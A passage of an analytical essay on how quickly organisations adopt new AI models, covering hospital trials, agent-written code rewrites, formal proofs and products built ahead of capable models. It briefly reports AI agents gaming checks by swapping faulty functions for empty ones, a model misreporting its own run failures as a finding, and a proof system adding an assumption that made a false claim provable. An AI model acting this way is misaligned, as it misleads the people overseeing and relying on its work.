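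The trusts in the English programme tested their tools on old scans, then ran them in "shadow mode", in which the AI processed new scans but did not yet affect patients' care. The length of such a trial depends partly on how rare the important cases are. To be about 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 2% of cancers, a hospital would need to test it on about 150 cancers and find that it missed none. A hospital that diagnosed ten lung cancers a month would need 15 months to collect that many. A better tool is more likely to pass this test, but it would still need to be tested on the same number of cases.

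The hospital can avoid most of that wait when testing a system that reads scans by using its archive, because it already knows which of those patients had cancer. An archive is less useful for testing a system that decides what to do next. If the system recommends surgery for a patient whose doctor chose to wait, the records contain only the outcome of waiting. The more a capability jump lets AI act instead of just giving an opinion, the more of the testing has to happen in real time.

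Patients can benefit before all of that testing is finished. A hospital could start by using the new system only for the tasks the old one did, and add others as evidence came in. It would get some of the improvement immediately, but might take years to use the abilities that made the new system such a large jump.

A developer planning a one-step release could also let some reviewers use the model before the public, much as Anthropic did for selected organisations with Claude Mythos Preview. If hospitals and regulators had secret access for six months before release, they could finish much of the security and safety testing by release day. The developer would have to trust all of them to keep the secret, and the reviewers would have to spend scarce staff time on a product they could not yet buy.

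## AI agents doing the work of integration

An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a customer's records, so a capable enough model could reduce the work needed to integrate it. With earlier technologies, people had to do this work themselves, such as rearranging factories for electric motors or fitting laser guide stars to telescopes. The best evidence of how much agents can reduce integration work comes from programmers who used them to rewrite large programs in 2026.

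### Two rewrites

Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

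Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's coding patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for errors, with instructions to assume it was wrong. This writing stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

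None of the new code worked at first, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. Once the agents had fixed those, they worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks and can run on either version of the program. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner had to watch the agents closely. Some undid one another's work, and others got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner usually responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

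The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, and that the team would never have attempted it that way. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has reason to present the project favourably, but his account includes 19 things that the rewrite broke and the team later fixed.

The new version replaced the old one in Bun's main code on 14 May. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it on 17 June. On 8 July, eight weeks after the rewrite was finished, other users could still get it only as a preview. Checking and releasing the program therefore took several times longer than rewriting it, even though Anthropic owned both Bun and Claude Code, its first large user.

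GitHub similarly moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. GitHub replaced the program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes that people reviewed, and kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026).

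Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, is somewhat sceptical of headlines that credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The $120,000 covers only the AI, and if the changes were of equal size, reviewers had over 6,000 lines to review in each.

The two projects ended with roughly the same amount of Rust, but GitHub's took about nine times as long. The programs differ, so human review and uninterrupted releases may explain only part of the gap. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since moved the software behind another product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

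Sumner and Toub both describe work that would not have happened without agents. Cheaper integration may therefore lead organisations to take on projects they used to reject, more than it shortens the projects they would have done anyway. For example, a small hospital whose record system is too old to connect to an AI model might now be able to afford a new record system.

### Could proofs replace part of a security review?

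Agents can also produce evidence that software is safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years.

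*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the small test programs that many libraries already include, which feed the library random data to see whether it crashes. Software turns each test into a mathematical statement that the test program will never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library and proves the statement for the new version. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but hardly anyone needs to read it, because the checker would reject a false step.

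People still have to decide whether the statement being proved covers enough. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. Its test program opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. A correct proof can show that this sequence never fails, but the library can still be unsafe when another program uses it differently. If the file has 64 bytes and that program requests 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second request. The library copies 40 anyway, including 16 bytes of memory that it should never have touched.

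Lim and colleagues propose test programs that cover every permitted sequence of requests. They published these programs for 29 libraries as a challenge, because proving anything about arbitrary sequences is harder.

Other mistakes never cause a crash. A medical records program could show one patient's results to another and keep running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

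Someone could state a stronger property, such as "no patient can see another's results", and ask an agent to prove that. But the agent might also get the statement wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their example is easy to check.

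The cryptography company Succinct found that most of the human work in one such project went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. They may have to check a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was much easier than checking the original argument by hand. However, in an outside review of a formal verification of part of another Succinct product, Gunton described gaps that had come to light only after the verification.

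Proofs could shorten the part of a security review in which experts look for certain flaws in the code. They might save the most time on updates, because an agent could prove the same statement for each new version and reviewers wouldn't have to reread the statement. Reviewers would first have to accept a proof in place of a test. They would also still have to ask who can see the data, where the supplier stores it and what happens after a breach, because a proof that a program won't crash doesn't answer those questions.

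### Why programming is a favourable case

In both rewrites, the old program showed what the new one should do, so an agent could test its code, see that the code had failed and try again thousands of times without asking anyone. A hospital that wants AI to help decide when to send patients home has no such test, because its doctors may disagree about the right answer and the result may take weeks to appear.

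Few people had to agree, either. Sumner decided to attempt the rewrite, judged the results and merged them. Users had nothing to learn, and "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the rewrite. The Theorem project needed nobody's permission to prove things about public code, but its repairs help users only if each library's maintainers accept them. The backlog of unrepaired flaws shows how long that can take.

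An earlier project at Microsoft went more slowly. The team that maintains .NET, a widely used set of programming tools, kept full responsibility for everything it released. Microsoft reports that over ten months, a coding agent proposed 878 changes to the main part of .NET and the team accepted 535 (61%), which added over 95,000 lines. The agents were older and weaker, and the team was making many separate changes instead of translating a finished program. But the team was also working on code where, by its own account, a mistake could do outsized damage, and most organisations would be similarly cautious with their payroll or patient records.

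Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that have no answer key and that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. It graded the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

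A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because someone has to find out what is wrong with the other 35%, and the model may have done only the easy parts. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A customer's staff could easily miss a similar error when an agent reports on whether its own installation worked.

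Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on ones that needed judgment. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that standard tests of office work are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. Installing AI in an organisation involves both clearly defined tasks and ones that need judgment. For example, writing the code that connects a model to a record system is clearly defined once somebody has decided which records the model may read and which of three conflicting address fields is correct, and those decisions need judgment.

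Epoch AI's test also shows how quickly a delay in adoption can end. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Its staff already knew the models well and needed no outside approval, so they could start using the model for this work almost as soon as it was good enough.

AI companies still send people to do some of this work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both built up teams of "forward-deployed engineers", a practice that the data company Palantir had made popular. These engineers work with a customer to fit a model to its data and procedures. The teams' existence suggests that models cannot yet install themselves in any organisation, but it does not show how much of the work models cannot do, because the teams also help to sell the product and find out what customers want. A fall in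 the number of engineers needed per customer would be evidence that integration was getting easier.

### A 24-month rollout

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large organisation takes 24 months to put an AI system into use. Ten of those months are technical work, and 14 go on decisions, training and approval, one step after another. If agents do the technical work k times as fast, the rollout takes

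T = 10/k + 14

months. Making the technical work ten times faster reduces it to one month and the whole rollout to 15. Making it a hundred times faster saves less than one more month, and even instant technical work would leave 14. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that does not get faster limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

To finish in three months, the organisation would have to cut the other 14 months to two. The table shows one possible breakdown of those 14 months.

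| Step | Months now | Months in a three-month rollout | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 10 | 1 | Agents do it ten times faster |
| Choosing a supplier, budget and contract | 5 | 0.5 | An existing supplier adds the system under a current contract, and one manager can approve it |
| Security and data-protection approval | 4 | No extra time | Reviewers finish during the month of technical work |
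| Training | 2 | 0.5 | Staff learn mostly by using the system |
| Supervised trial and final approval | 3 | 1 | Past records provide most of the evidence |
| Total | 24 | 3 | |

A better model could help with several of these changes by drafting the security documents, answering reviewers' questions the same day and teaching each employee individually. It could not give a manager the authority to sign, and reviewers might want a longer trial because the model is new. The organisation can make some of the other changes before it knows what the next model will be, by agreeing contracts that allow upgrades and letting reviewers start before the engineers finish.

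The same improvement in agents would do far more for an organisation that makes decisions quickly. A company with ten months of technical work but only two of decisions, training and approval would finish in three months instead of 12, with no other change. Agents that could install themselves would therefore widen the gap between fast and slow adopters, at least at first.

The timing of a release also matters more once technical work is quick. Under a staged release, an organisation could spend some of the 14 months on contracts, training and approval while the model was still improving. After a secret one-step release, it could not start any of these until release day, and its agents might finish the technical work before the first committee met.

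## Products built before the models could support them

A software company can build a product before any model is good enough to run it, whereas a hospital's committees can't review a model until they know it exists. If a better model later makes the product work, customers can start using it with little or no wait for product development. The company is betting on future models by spending early, unlike a buyer who waits for the next version before spending anything.

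Altman recommended this strategy to start-ups on a podcast in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*, he said start-ups could assume either that models would stay the same or that each release would be much better. He thought 95% of them should assume the second, and warned that OpenAI might "steamroll" those that did not. When a new model removes a weakness, a company that sells a fix for it loses its business, while a product held back by it improves without further work by the company.

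Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in a podcast transcript published by Versolexis, "We build for the model six months from now." He advises founders to look for tasks that models do badly today, because the models will get better at them. Both men work for companies that sell models, and a start-up that builds for a future model is likely to become a customer for it.

### Bolt.new

StackBlitz, founded in 2017, spent seven years on software that lets programmers build and run web applications inside a browser tab. Developers liked it, but few would pay for it. Poyar reports in *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* that the company's annual recurring revenue (the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a year) had stalled at $0.7 million and that the company was weeks from shutting down.

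Early in 2024, StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, tried to build a product that would turn a written description into a working web application. In a podcast interview later that year, Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents*, he says the company shelved the idea because the best models could not yet write code accurately or quickly enough. In June he got access to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it far better. He returned to the prototype by 1 July and launched it as Bolt.new on 3 October.

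Simons had hoped that Bolt.new might add $100,000 a year to revenue by the end of 2024. After four weeks, subscription revenue was running at $4 million a year. It reached $20 million a year within two months, according to AI Engineer's *Bolt.new* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Simons, or three months, according to Poyar. After five months it was $40 million a year.

The same people had the same idea in February and in July, so the new model probably made most of the difference. Simons guesses that model quality matters about tenfold, and that a company's own engineering can multiply the result by another three or four. He also recalls a "huge bump" in the share of paying visitors after Anthropic updated the model that autumn. But StackBlitz released a new version of its own software at the same time, so the bump isn't clear evidence that a better model can improve a finished product immediately.

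Bolt.new still had a product delay of about three months, even with a prototype and seven years of relevant engineering. StackBlitz had done most of that engineering without AI in mind. It had built the browser software for programmers, who mostly knew how to set up their own computers. People who had never programmed needed it much more, but had no use for it until a model could write the code for them. StackBlitz planned the prototype, but it was partly luck that the company already had the browser software the product also needed.

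Many of Bolt.new's first customers did not stay. In Asplund's *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, a later interview, Simons says that people building apps for fun left quickly because nothing stopped them from switching to a competitor. The company turned to business customers, who stayed longer but were often confused about how to adopt tools that changed so fast. Bolt.new's early revenue therefore shows that uptake was quick, but it is little evidence of how long anyone took to reorganise their work.

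### Claude Code

Cherny started on Claude Code in September 2024, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Build for the model six months from now*, a summary of the podcast. Anthropic engineers were using it two days after he had a working version. According to the newsletter Product Tapas, Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it, and Cherny said he had only posted about it.

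Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public in May. At launch, it wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's own code. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, another summary of his remarks, says that it was a poor fit for users for the first few months because the model was not yet capable enough. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code* that by June 2026, Cherny had not written any code by hand for about eight months.

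Revenue grew fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table gives run-rate revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026).

| Date | Claude Code's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Under $1.25 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |
| End of March | Over $6 billion |
| End of April | Over $10 billion |
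| June | Over $14 billion |
| 10 August | About $15.1 billion |

The February figure comes from Anthropic, which said the number had more than doubled since the start of the year. The figures for March to June come from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The last is an outside tracker's estimate, published by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026).

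This roughly fits Cherny's advice, although Claude Code had been in use for over a year, rather than six months, when its revenue took off. But the better models also sold well outside Claude Code. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. If all these figures are right, revenue from everything other than Claude Code roughly tripled in that time, while Claude Code's grew at least fourfold. Having a product ready probably helped, but most of what Anthropic gained from its new models that spring came from outside Claude Code.

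The next improvement had a smaller effect on adoption. In early June, SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that a Mythos-class release could increase interest in Claude Code, especially for security work. Fable 5 came out that month, but its safeguards blocked much of the security work. It was then suspended, and returned in July. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by only 5.2%, while OpenAI's Codex grew by 20.8%. One explanation is that most of the developers who were easy to win over already had Claude Code.

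Price was another obstacle. Customers could select the stronger model, Fable 5, on the day it came out, but many did not think it was worth the extra cost. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, gives figures from Ramp, which issues cards to businesses. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models, and the older, cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames stronger competition and Fable's rules on keeping customers' data.

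Cherny also says that Anthropic has rewritten Claude Code so often that no part of it is more than six months old. So most of the code Anthropic wrote in 2024 was no use to it in 2026, but it still had the users, the team's experience and a place in programmers' daily work. A start-up that spent two years preparing for an unseen model without releasing anything would have the code but none of these other benefits.

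### Products that came too early

AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop. A user gave it a goal, and the model divided the goal into tasks and tried to carry them out without further instructions. A Latent Space host called AutoGPT the biggest thing of 2023, but said late in 2024 that it was "not really relevant anymore". Claude Code and Codex later succeeded with much the same idea.

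The models were at least part of the problem. Alex Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on a podcast from the investment firm a16z that agents had been a buzzword for two years but that "basically, no agent really works". The Latent Space host gave a different reason, saying that people who had an agent for everything did not know what to do with it. Better models could make agents work, but people might still not know how to use them. When capable models did arrive, programmers mostly took up newer tools designed for programming. Progress had gone in AutoGPT's direction, but by then its early fame gave it little advantage.

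Founders whose bets failed seldom give conference talks about them, so the published stories make building early look safer than it is. Simons's account includes some evidence of the risk. Two weeks before Bolt.new launched, a buyer acquired one of StackBlitz's competitors and stripped it for parts. Simons thinks the company could have been a serious rival if its money had lasted. StackBlitz tried about five ideas in the year before Bolt.new. Early users were as enthusiastic about its original product, which made little money, as they later were about Bolt.new, so Simons could not have used their reactions to decide which one to back.

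Survivors' stories are poor evidence of how often building early works. Suppose that 100 start-ups each have enough money for 12 months, and that each needs an improvement in models that has an 8% chance of arriving in any given month. About 63 get it in time and 37 close. If the monthly chance is 4%, about 39 survive and 61 close. In both cases, every surviving founder can truthfully say that building early and holding on worked. To judge the strategy, a researcher would need a list of everyone who tried it, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

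### Preparing for a model nobody can test

If a large capability jump were released all at once, without intermediate models, more start-ups would run out of money before it arrived. StackBlitz shelved its Bolt.new prototype for only about four months. If Anthropic had withheld Claude 3.5 Sonnet and released something much better a year later, StackBlitz would probably have closed by then. A large company could afford to keep a shelved project for years, so the products ready on release day would come mostly from large companies.

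Builders would also find it harder to predict what future models could do. Simons could try the idea on the models of February 2024, see that their code was too slow and inaccurate, and try again in June. With each public model, builders can see which problems are disappearing and how fast. During a long period of secrecy, they would have to extrapolate from old models, and might conclude that progress had stalled. Even without secrecy, faster progress makes it harder to know what to build. Altman said in 2026 that the next six months might bring as much progress as the previous two years, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*. If he is right, a founder who follows Cherny's six-month rule has to plan for about four times as much improvement as before.

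How much a product built in advance helps depends on which abilities improve. Suppose a company sells an app that writes notes from doctors' appointments, and the hidden model makes a hundredth as many errors. Everybody expected errors to fall, so the company can switch models on the first day and remove some checks later. Now suppose the hidden model can also detect early Parkinson's disease from a patient's voice. The app may delete its recordings after an hour, and nobody has designed a screen for the result or decided which patients should see a specialist. The company would have to start this work after the release, however good its note-taking app was. ChatGPT was late for a similar reason, because OpenAI had a suitable model for months before turning it into a public chatbot.

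Early access would let some companies start sooner. Simons says that StackBlitz got "kind of a sneak peek" at new models, and Contrary Research also says the company had early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic released that model publicly on 20 June, so the head start was at most a few weeks. After a year of secrecy, a partner with early access could have a tested product ready on release day. A competitor without it might need about three months, as StackBlitz did, or less if agents now write most of the code. Developers would probably give early access to companies that already build for future models. Ramp is one candidate because, according to Anthropic's *Q&A*, its engineers "refuse to build for the model that exists today".

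The developer's own products would be in the best position, because its staff could use the hidden model every day and notice uses that nobody had planned. Anthropic's staff found such a use for Claude Code when a data scientist worked out how to open a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, to have it query a database. The rest of the data science team followed within a week. Anthropic took this as a sign that people who do not program wanted an agent too, and in January 2026 it released Claude Cowork for office work. Anthropic says in its filing for a stock market listing that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), though Anthropic had many more customers by the time it released Cowork.

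A laboratory could make the same kind of discovery with a secret model, but only about work its own staff do. To find out what the model could do for a hospital, it would have to give some hospitals secret access and choose them before it knew which kinds of medicine the model was good at.
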